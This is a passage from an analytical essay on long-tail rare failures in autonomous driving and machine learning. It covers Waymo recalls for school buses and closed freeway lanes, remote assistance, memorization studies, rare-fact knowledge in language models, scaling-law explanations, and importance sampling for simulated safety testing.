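This example depends on fat-tailed severity, not on the number of kinds of fire. For the average to be infinite, fires that are ten times rarer must be at least ten times as expensive, without limit. Real policies cap payouts, and the number of buildings that can burn is finite. Suppose fires ten times as expensive are exactly ten times rarer, but every fire costs between $1 million and $10 billion. Preventing all fires below $100 million would then halve the average loss, which is a large gain. The argument's proponent accepted that losses usually have a limit and based the argument on the number of unrelated rare problems instead.

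The example is a car with 100 subsystems, in which any six can interact to cause a new kind of failure. The proponent counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a problem could occur. If 30% of the car's problems are of this sort, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one by one and make no visible difference. The trillion is too high because it counts the same six subsystems in every order, but there are still about 1.2 billion different groups of six.

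The weak point is the step from possible failures to likely ones. One critic replied that real cars fail in simpler ways, for example by mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The proponent answered that engineers with problems like that have not yet reached the long tail. That may be so, but the number of possible failures still doesn't determine how much fixing the common ones helps. Suppose each of the 1.2 billion groups can cause one kind of failure, and engineers fix the thousand most common kinds:

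| Frequencies of the failures | Share of failures that remain |
|---|---|
| All equally likely | more than 99.9999% |
| Zipf rule, a = 0.1 | 40% |
| Zipf rule, a = 1 | 0.06% |

The argument therefore requires evidence about how often different failures occur, which nobody has published for driverless cars. In Adams's IBM data, removing a fairly small number of frequent faults brought most of the benefit.

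### How low is low enough?

Another critic accepted that the tail exists but doubted that a product has to cover all of it. The critic argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which testing can achieve in many fields. In the critic's made-up example, a product might win 1% of its market if it fails 0.1% of the time, half the market at 0.01%, and 99% at 0.001%. Large technology companies write buggy software, fix it as complaints arrive, and make a lot of money.

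The proponent agreed about those companies, and said their products are full of bugs because customers can live with the bugs. If even one bug in a hundred killed somebody, lawsuits would have closed the companies years ago. Automatic emergency braking is similarly valuable without handling every rare case, because a human driver handles the rest.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Koopman also says the question has always been whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, not whether they can catch every one. The answer depends on how low the acceptable failure rate is and how fast the actual rate falls. If failures come only from unseen kinds, cutting the rate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, takes 10,000 times as much experience under a Zipf rule with a = 1, and a million times as much with a = 0.5. With K equally likely kinds,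 it takes only another 4.6 × K observations.

The critic also thought that an AI system capable enough to be very dangerous would generalize well, and so would handle rare cases or learn as it went. The proponent replied that a system could predict the world extremely well and still misread what people want from it in unusual cases.

### School buses

Stopped school buses are an ordinary hazard, since buses make stops every school day. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped while a bus shows its signals, but Waymo's cars began driving past these buses in the fall of 2025.

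Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the way. The first known case was on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and by November 17 all 3,067 affected cars had the correction. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

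So the situation was common. The fault was a conflict between two priorities that an update had exposed, and the filing doesn't list a lack of training examples as a cause. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's test, a developer can add new failures while removing old ones, and the coverage formulas don't account for that.

The correction reached the whole fleet, but the violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a lawyer for the Austin Independent School District, who wrote that five of the district's 19 recorded violations came after Waymo's November 5 letter about software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that can't explain the later violations. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*,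 and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one on March 25.

In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the rollout, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

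The correction did not end the violations, but it may well have made them less frequent, even though most of them came after it. The rollout ended about three months into the school year, and nearly a year then passed before the investigation opened. If 60% of the violations came after the correction, the number per month of school would still have fallen by about half.

The later violations may also have had other causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one on January 12. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed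 the same bus. This was not the fault described in the recall filing, because the car stopped and then drove on after the assistant's answer.

Marshall reported in Wired in March 2026 that the Austin district also tried, without success, to help train the cars. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to drive directly from sensor data instead of following separate hand-built steps. Once such a network has learned a bad behavior, engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it. Koopman calls this speculation, and it gets little support from the one cause Waymo has described in detail, the conflict of priorities.

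### Closed freeway lanes

Road construction is also common, although any one car seldom encounters a closed freeway lane. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The spring entries below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the account of the fall incidents comes from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

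| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software |
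| October 1 to November 6 | At least eight similar incidents | Released an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| A few days later | Three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones | Recalled the fleet |

According to the filing, the cars in the May incidents failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Only the failure of recognition could be a simple gap in the training data. The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could deal with similar ones partly by telling its cars about them in advance, which does not require the cars to recognize anything.

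By June 29, Waymo had installed the software it wrote after the May incidents on every driverless car. Cars had begun returning to freeways on June 25, and similar incidents resumed within about three months. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving in all its markets for the second time that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The new recall covered all 4,488 driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and in late November it was still working on a remedy.

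Seven cars making the same mistake on the same day are weaker evidence than seven separate failures, because the cars ran the same software and may have met the same closure. But the failures overall happened months apart and in different places, so a single road layout can't explain them all.

### Rarer cases

Other recalls involved more unusual situations. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Most drivers rarely see a flood, but the car detected the hazard and failed only in how it responded. That same day Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 cars could drive, to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. The restriction makes the cars less likely to encounter a flooded road but doesn't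 improve how they handle one. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

One of the November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the Waymo obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. This fits Koopman's description of a rare combination, since officers and obstructions are both ordinary. Waymo completed the update on November 6, and a month is too short to tell whether it worked.

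The towed pickup in Phoenix was rare in the world too, and Waymo's correction for it reached the whole fleet within about a month. It is hard to judge how well the correction works from the absence of further collisions. If such pickups turn up once every 10 million miles, as supposed earlier, then by the rule of three the fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without a repeat to show that the correction had any effect, even if the cars used to hit every one. A bad fix for a very rare case can therefore go unnoticed for years, far longer than the weeks it takes to notice a bad fix for school buses.

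### Asking a person for help

Robotaxi companies do not wait until their software can handle everything. A car that is unsure what to do can contact a remote assistant, who looks at its surroundings through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a way forward. Koopman regards this as an admission that developers cannot cover the tail in advance. He argues that remote assistants are essential to safety, and that four things have to go right:

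- The car has to recognize that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may depend on something the car passed earlier, such as a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
- The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The assistant has to be right, because the car usually cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

In the Austin incident of January 12, the car met the first condition, but the assistant did not meet the last. The freeway incidents show the harder problem, which is that nothing prompts a car to request help with a construction zone it has not recognized. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the situations it has learned least about.

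He gives an example from his own driving. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd, though he didn't know what was wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between the person and the dog, he would have snagged the leash.

Suppose a car asks a remote assistant for help in a share q of the situations it can't handle, and the assistant resolves a share h of those requests in time. The share of these situations that still goes wrong is 1 − qh. If q is 90% and h is 95%, remote assistance prevents about 86% of the failures. If the car asks only half the time, remote assistance can prevent at most half of them, even if assistants resolve every request in time.

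When this works, it replaces a large amount of data. If qh reaches 90%, failures fall tenfold, which would otherwise take a thousand times as much data under a Zipf rule with a = 0.5. But people are still needed, and if the share of unfamiliar situations stays the same, the number of requests grows in proportion to the miles driven.

Time is another limit. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. At 65 mph a car travels more than 900 feet in ten seconds, so on a freeway it must usually slow down or stop safely before anyone can help. After the May incidents, Waymo enabled its assistants to do more once a car had entered a freeway construction zone. That can limit the harm from the car's mistake but can't prevent the mistake.

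### What incident reports leave out

Nobody files a report when a car handles something strange well, so the 24 violations in Austin are hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. The failure rate would be 2.4% if there were 1,000 such encounters, but only 0.024% if there were 100,000. Waymo said that its update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but we can't confirm or refute that from a list of violations.

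Because successes are missing from the records, it is also hard to tell how well a correction has worked. More incidents can mean that the software has become worse, or that a growing fleet is encountering more buses and closed lanes. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes does account for the miles on which nothing happened, but such an average can stay low while the cars fail repeatedly in one situation.

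Which failures appear in the news also depends partly on whether someone has a reason to record them. The school bus that the Waymo passed on January 12 had cameras designed to catch vehicles that fail to stop. A car that misjudges an unusual scene on an empty street may be recorded only in the company's own logs.

A company's internal records can fill some of these gaps, but a log of requests for help omits situations in which the car was wrong and did not request help. A Good-Turing estimate from that log therefore gives only the chance that the next request will be of a new kind.

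## Experiments: must a learner have seen the rare case?

The coverage formulas assume that a learner fails on every case it has not seen. This is nearly right for some tasks, since nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure museum from the founding years of other museums. But it is badly wrong for tasks like addition, where a child who has learned the method can sum two numbers that nobody has added before. Rare situations on the road probably fall in between.

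### Feldman's theorem

Large neural networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, including bizarre and mislabeled examples. Textbooks treat this as a fault, because learning a wrong label shouldn't help with anything else. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed that the long tail explains this near-perfect fit.

He defines memorization by comparing many training runs that include a particular example with many that leave it out. The memorization score is the difference in how often the network labels that example correctly. If a network recognizes a certain photo of a bee 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.8. An example that the network would get right anyway scores about zero.

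In Feldman's model, each class is a mixture of subgroups, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Some subgroups appear exactly once in the n training examples. Remembering such a singleton is worthwhile if its subgroup has a probability near 1/n, because more of the same will turn up later, but useless if the subgroup is far rarer. The learner cannot tell from a single example how common the subgroup is, so to get close to the best possible accuracy it has to remember the useless singletons along with the useful ones.

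The theorem puts a price on not doing so. For any learner, the expected error is at least

best possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the average probability of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

τ = Σ p_k² (1 − p_k)^(n−1) / Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^(n−1).

Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the k-th kind has probability proportional to 1/k. This gives a tail exponent of zero, which is possible only because the list is finite. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ is about 0.47/n. Multiplying the number of singletons by τ shows that about 8% of future situations belong to kinds seen exactly once. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, so a learner that ignores its singletons loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. By Good-Turing, another 17% of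 future situations belong to kinds the learner has never seen, and guessing on those gives even the best learner an error of about 15%. Ignoring the singletons raises that to about 22%. If few kinds had probabilities near 1/n, ignoring the singletons would barely increase the error.

Feldman's theorem concerns what a learner should do with kinds of example it has seen once. It does not prove that a learner must have seen a kind to handle it. Feldman assumes that, for many rare kinds, the learner can't predict the label from the rest of the data. When the learner can predict the label, it will fit the example without memorizing it.

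*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger result for some artificial tasks. A nearly optimal learner for these tasks has to store almost everything about many of the examples that are the only ones of their kind, including details irrelevant to the task. A single example doesn't show which details define its kind and which are accidental. A person who sees one pickup towed backwards knows from other vehicles that its color doesn't matter. The proof assumes that the subgroups are unrelated, which rules out this sort of help, though Brown and colleagues believe weaker versions of the result would hold without that assumption.

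### Removing the memorized examples

Measuring memorization exactly as Feldman defines it would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with thousands. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

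In ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images therefore helped accuracy slightly more than average ones. They included unusual photographs as well as mislabeled ones.

In a second experiment, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the network had memorized the training image and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images. Most of these test images were paired with only one training image. They then removed the training images in those pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, and retrained the network 100 times. The last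 row below is derived from the other two.

| CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 dependent images | 72.1% | 45.4% |
| The other 9,112 | 76.4% | 76.3% |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy was on test images for which a similar training image had been removed, as the long-tail explanation predicts. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which is a flaw in the data collection. But in more than 80% of the pairs the effect was smaller, and most of those pairs were separate photographs of similar things.

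Feldman and Zhang picked these images because each depended on a particular training example, but the network still got 45.4% of them right without it, as the table shows. Random guessing among 100 classes would get 1%. Even for the images where a single example mattered most, having seen it helped a lot but was not strictly necessary.

The networks memorized far more training images than could be shown to help on the test set. About 18,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 had a memorization score above 0.25, but the experiment found only about a thousand pairs. The size of the test set may explain much of this gap. A subgroup with a probability of one in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, so most of the benefit of remembering such a subgroup would not appear in the test results.

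*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that seems at first to contradict Feldman. The researchers gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and added a small layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. The layer can succeed only if that representation identifies the individual image. On ImageNet it eventually succeeded for about 70% of the training images. Penalizing the network for making these predictions possible raised its accuracy on new images by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.

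The improvement disappeared when data were scarce. The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, and it did not help networks trained on small portions of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with a deliberately long tail, the network could no longer recognize the classes that had few training images. Becker and colleagues suggest that the features shared by a class's training images define the class when there are many images, but may be coincidences when there are only a few. A network that can't memorize individual images then has only those shared features to rely on.

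Even the gain on the full dataset is weak evidence that networks don't need memorization, because the penalty applied only to the last layer and memorization increased in earlier ones. When Becker and colleagues penalized every layer, the gain disappeared.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that research on memorization often fails to distinguish between rare classes, unusual examples of common classes, and errors. The same problem arises in a fleet's incident log, where a sensor glitch and a strange scene may each appear once, although only the scene is worth learning.

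### Rare facts in language models

Facts come closest to fitting the assumption behind the coverage formulas, because an arbitrary fact can't be inferred from other facts. By 2023, researchers had found that language models were unreliable on less popular facts, and that their accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites both results and extends the second to recent models.

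Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and dropped 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. A typical hard question asks when a little-known institution was founded, or asks for the research field and one work of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li tested 201 models released up to June 2026 on the questions. Among models whose size is public, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

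Part of that steady rise comes from the design of the test. Li sorted most questions by which of six reference models, running from small to very large, could answer them, so larger models were bound to do better. Comparing models released at different times is more informative. The number of parameters needed for a given level of reasoning skill has been halving about every three and a half months. If the number needed for a given level of factual knowledge had fallen as fast, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

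Li's explanation is that a network can find a shorter way to represent a skill but not an arbitrary fact. Someone who knows that a university opened between 1500 and 2025 still needs about nine more bits to name the year. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact only if the model has stored it. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, and the benefit vanished on the most obscure questions.

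Li used one of Google's Gemini 3 models to sort the questions. Excluding the Gemini 3 models, the best overall scores were 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 80.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the second most obscure tier, versions of GPT-5.5 got 67% to 72%. In the most obscure tier, the leading models got about 22% to 28% and the median model about 8%. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and Li found about nine questions in that tier that were too easy to belong there. Scores can also understate what a model knows. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6, but it also declined to answer more often.

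When a model gets a fact wrong, either the fact was missing from its training data or the model saw it and didn't learn it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, could tell the difference because they controlled the data. They trained models of several sizes on artificial records of individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Each model failed on facts below a certain frequency, and the threshold was lower for larger models. A small model could see a fact many times and still not learn it, because more common facts took up its limited capacity. A model therefore has to see an arbitrary fact to learn it, but seeing it may not be enough.

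A learner can get around this limit by looking things up. Li cites a 2023 study in which models that could retrieve documents succeeded on unpopular facts where memory alone failed. Telling Waymo's cars about planned closures works the same way, since the location of next week's roadworks is an arbitrary fact that no amount of driving would reveal.

### New combinations of known parts

Many rare situations are new combinations of things a learner has already seen separately. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, tested whether a network can combine things it has seen only once each. Their networks were given three small pictures that each stood for a number, and had to output the sum. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits. The other ten were characters from a separate collection, which were assigned values from 0 to 9 and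 appeared exactly once each in training. The test examples contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training.

Three of the networks processed each picture separately and then combined the results. Their test loss, a measure of error, was between 0.14 and 0.18. A fourth network mixed the three pictures from its first layer onward. Like the others, it fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test loss was 23. When Zhou and colleagues trained the first three networks with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept them from memorizing the single examples, the test loss rose to between 0.6 and 2.9. To do well on the test, a network therefore needed both to remember the rare parts and to have a structure that could combine them.

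When composition works, it greatly reduces the experience needed. Suppose every road scene contains three of a thousand equally common things. A learner that treats each group of three as a separate kind faces 166 million kinds, and needs about 765 million scenes before 99% of new scenes are familiar. If the learner only needs to have seen each thing separately, about 1,900 scenes are enough.

But addition is an unusually easy form of composition. A character worth 7 adds 7 whatever is next to it, and the designers of the successful networks had built them to treat the pictures separately. In Koopman's examples, a stop sign means something different on a student's backpack or in a construction worker's hand, so a learner could know every part of the scene and still get it wrong. Errors can also accumulate across parts. Zhou and colleagues show that in a simple linear version of the task with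 noisy training labels, the error can grow in proportion to the number of parts in the combination that the learner has seen only once.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* studies a richer kind of composition, in which rules build on other rules. A class label produces a pair of hidden symbols, each of which produces another pair, and so on down to a row of visible symbols. The network sees only this row and must predict the label. With three levels, 25 symbols at each level and 25 rules for expanding each symbol, there are 25^8, or about 150 billion, possible inputs. If the rules are equally common, the theory implies that a deep network needs on the order of 25^4, or 390,000, examples to learn all the rules, so it can learn them without seeing most of the possible inputs.

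Long tails matter here too, but they consist of rules instead of whole situations. When the rules at one level follow a Zipf distribution with tail exponent a, the classification error eventually falls as P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of examples. Hutter derived the same exponent for a learner that can't generalize at all. A learner that generalizes can use each rule on a vast number of inputs, but it still learns the rare rules last.

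Having to discover the rules also increases the number of examples the network needs. Hutter's learner needs only one encounter with each kind, whereas in the example above, a rare rule has to appear roughly 600 times in a given position before its connection with the label can be distinguished from chance. A fleet that encountered a rare rule of the road only a few times might not learn it this way, even if the rule were simple to state.

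### Does the tail explain scaling laws?

Hutter attributes power-law learning curves to the learner learning progressively rarer cases from a long tail, and this explanation may also apply to language models. If this were the only cause, we could infer how heavy the tail is from the slope of the curve.

The theory of hierarchical data gives a reason for doubt. The exponent no longer depends on a when the task changes from predicting the class label to predicting the next symbol, which is the task developers use to train language models. A Zipf distribution of rules changes the local details of the curve, but the hierarchical structure sets its overall slope.

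Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, took this idea to real text. Their argument has three steps:

- The statistical connection between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A model can use the connection only if it stands out from random noise in the training data, and this noise shrinks as 1/√P. The distance over which the model can use context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
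- A longer context makes the next word less uncertain. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor roughly as n^(−γ).
- Putting these together, the model's loss approaches its floor as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured β and γ in two collections of text and compared the predictions with the learning curves of small language models.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
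|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by AI | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 136 times as much |

The curves matched the predictions well. Hutter's formula could produce the same two exponents with a = 0.23 and a = 0.16, but only because a can take any value. A fair test would require defining the kinds and measuring their frequencies separately. Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit their exponent to the overall learning curve, but they needed trained models to estimate γ. Their test covers contexts of a few tens of words or word fragments, and they leave open whether the theory holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of them.

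Pan and colleagues defend a version of the tail explanation. In their model, a learner picks up the syntax of a language first and then its facts, in order of frequency. Error due to syntax falls as 1/N, where N is the number of training sentences, and error due to facts falls more slowly, as a power law. If we express their assumptions about fact frequencies as a tail exponent a, the power is again a/(1+a). In their experiments on artificial data, larger models learned progressively rarer facts.

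The two accounts may describe different parts of the error. Most words in ordinary text depend on grammar and on what has just come before, while few depend on an obscure fact. Longer context could then drive the overall curve, while the long tail controls accuracy on rare facts. If so, average loss is a poor measure of how well a model covers rare cases. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite 2026 experiments on random walks in which power-law learning curves appeared although the data contained no explicit power law. The curve alone therefore can't show which account is right, as Novikov also argued.

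### How little human drivers have seen

A person who drives 15,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 900,000 miles. At the death rate RAND used, about one per 100 million miles, that distance involves 0.01 deaths on average. About 99 drivers in 100 will therefore never be in a fatal crash, and those who are may not survive to learn from it. Less serious crashes provide only slightly more practice, since RAND's figures imply that the same driver can expect fewer than two police-reported crashes and less than one reported injury.

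So people don't learn to avoid fatal crashes by having them, and they can't have met most kinds of unusual situation before. Suppose a driver meets an unfamiliar situation every thousand miles. Drivers would then face 100,000 unfamiliar situations for every death on the road. If they mishandled all of them, and only one mistake in a thousand killed somebody, the death rate would be about 100 times what it is. These numbers are invented, but it would be hard to choose plausible ones that made human drivers resemble Hutter's learner.

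The comparison is less helpful in explaining how people manage it, partly because mileage leaves out most of what a driver knows. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has spent many of them watching objects move and guessing what other people will do. Drivers also learn from other people's crashes through driving instructors and traffic laws. Engineers who design forgiving roads and cars help too, as do other road users who get out of the way.

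People can also respond sensibly to a situation without knowing what kind it is. Koopman slowed down for the dog on its hind legs before he understood that there was a leash. Slowing down suits thousands of different oddities, so a driver does not have to learn each one separately. But the driver does have to notice that something is odd, and Koopman thinks machine learning is weak at this.

The low death rate does not show that people handle rare situations well, either. It is an average over all miles, most of them routine, and many mistakes in strange situations do no harm, so drivers could be quite bad at unfamiliar situations and still have few fatal crashes. A machine might match the human death rate by being better than people on ordinary roads and worse when something strange happens.

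## Simulation and deliberate search for rare cases

Developers can stage a rare event to see how a car handles it instead of waiting for it to happen. Kalra and Paddock called for simulation and accelerated testing because road miles accumulate too slowly, and developers now use both to train cars as well as test them.

### The curse of rarity

Waiting for crashes to happen in ordinary driving is inefficient because almost everything a car records has nothing to do with them. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, or once every 530,000 miles. At 25 miles per hour, that distance takes about 21,000 hours to drive. If only the last ten seconds before a crash carry information about it, then about one second in every 7.6 million recorded is informative.

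Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity. Engineers often compensate for scarce training examples by giving them extra weight. But such methods usually work only when the imbalance is less than 1,000 to one, and imbalances in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one.

Routine data also create the noise that slows a network's learning from rare cases. Liu and Feng prove that if the training signals from routine examples average out to zero, a developer can discard those examples without changing the expected result, and that doing so reduces the noise. But the developer has to keep near misses because, as Liu and Feng point out, a network needs rewards from successful escapes as well as penalties from crashes.

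The problem gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car gets into fewer dangerous situations to learn from (*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing*, 2025).

Liu and Feng argue that rarity is the essential difficulty, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. They are right about measuring a single crash rate, because a one-in-a-million event takes the same number of miles to measure whether it comes in one form or ten thousand. But the number of forms does matter when building a simulator that has to contain them.

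### Importance sampling

The standard way to measure a rare event with fewer trials is importance sampling. It has four steps:

1. Specify the probability p(x) of each situation x in ordinary traffic.
2. Choose another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous situations are more common, and draw the simulated situations from it.
3. Run the car in each situation. If it crashes, record the weight p(x)/q(x), and otherwise record zero.
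4. Average these numbers over all the trials.

A situation that comes up a thousand times too often therefore counts for a thousandth as much. The expected average is the sum of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all the situations in which the car crashes, and the q(x) cancels to leave the true crash probability. This works only if q(x) is above zero wherever a crash can occur (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*).

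Suppose a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million. Measuring that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 crashes, as in RAND's calculation, which means simulating about 96 million ordinary trips.

Now suppose all these crashes happen when another vehicle cuts in and brakes hard. This maneuver occurs on one trip in 10,000, and the car then crashes 1% of the time, though the tester doesn't know that figure. The tester makes the maneuver occur on half of all simulated trips, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The car crashes on 0.5% of the simulated trips, and multiplying 0.005 by the weight of 0.0002 gives one in a million again. The same precision takes 19,000 trips, about 5,000 times fewer.

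Sarkar and Czarnecki explain that the ideal q(x) would draw only crashes, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every weight would then equal the crash probability, so a single trial would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing that probability.

A poor choice of q(x) can be worse than not using one at all. Suppose the maneuver causes only half of the crashes, and the rest happen when debris falls off a truck. The simulator includes falling debris, but the tester has not thought to make it more common.

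| Share of trips with the maneuver | Trips needed if it causes all crashes | Trips needed if it causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as in traffic | 96 million | 96 million |
| 50% | 19,000 | 96 million |
| 99% | 9,600 | 4.8 billion |
| 100% | 9,500 | no number is enough |

When the maneuver takes up half the trips, everything else becomes half as common. Debris crashes then occur once in four million trips and have a weight of about two, so measuring their contribution takes as long as ordinary sampling. At 99%, each debris crash has a weight of about 100, and the test needs 50 times as many trips as it would without importance sampling. At 100%, the estimate settles at half the true rate.

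The tester may get no warning of this, because after 19,000 trips at the 50% setting there is a 99.5% chance that no debris crash has occurred. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, with an apparent margin of error of less than 30%.

### Testing whole driving systems

Sarkar and Czarnecki's method needed about 10,000 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling, but their scene was simple. One car cut in front of another on a two-lane road, and the simulator varied only its speed and the gap between the two cars.

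A longer drive involves many more choices, and its weight is the product of the weights for each choice. If altering one choice raises the mean square of the weights by 10%, altering 100 independent choices raises it about 14,000-fold. Liu and Feng warn that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which they say has limited most tests of this kind to short scenes with few vehicles.

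In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to test an entire driving system, from images to steering. They simulated about 2 kilometers of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles, controlled by neural networks trained on videos of real traffic there. They measured danger by how close in time the car came to a collision, which is more informative than recording only whether it crashed.

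The study used the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution q(x). The simulator runs a batch of drives, and the algorithm picks out the most dangerous ones, such as the worst 1%, shifts q(x) toward them, and repeats. In drives sampled from the resulting distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common as under ordinary sampling, a modest gain compared with the simple cut-in. O'Kelly and colleagues had restricted the search so that the other drivers behaved reasonably like humans and the weights stayed stable. The benefit also depended on rarity. Importance sampling reduced the standard error by about a third, for the same number of drives, when the event had a probability of around one in 100,000, but it did not help when the probability was about one in 500. Finding the distribution took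 another 500,000 drives for a lidar-based system and 20,000 for a camera-based one, which these comparisons leave out.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, got much larger gains by altering very few of the surrounding vehicles' choices. These vehicles behave as in recorded traffic nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. They trained this network only on critical moments, when a crash could follow within about a second. In a preliminary experiment, where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress.

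They then counted the tests needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
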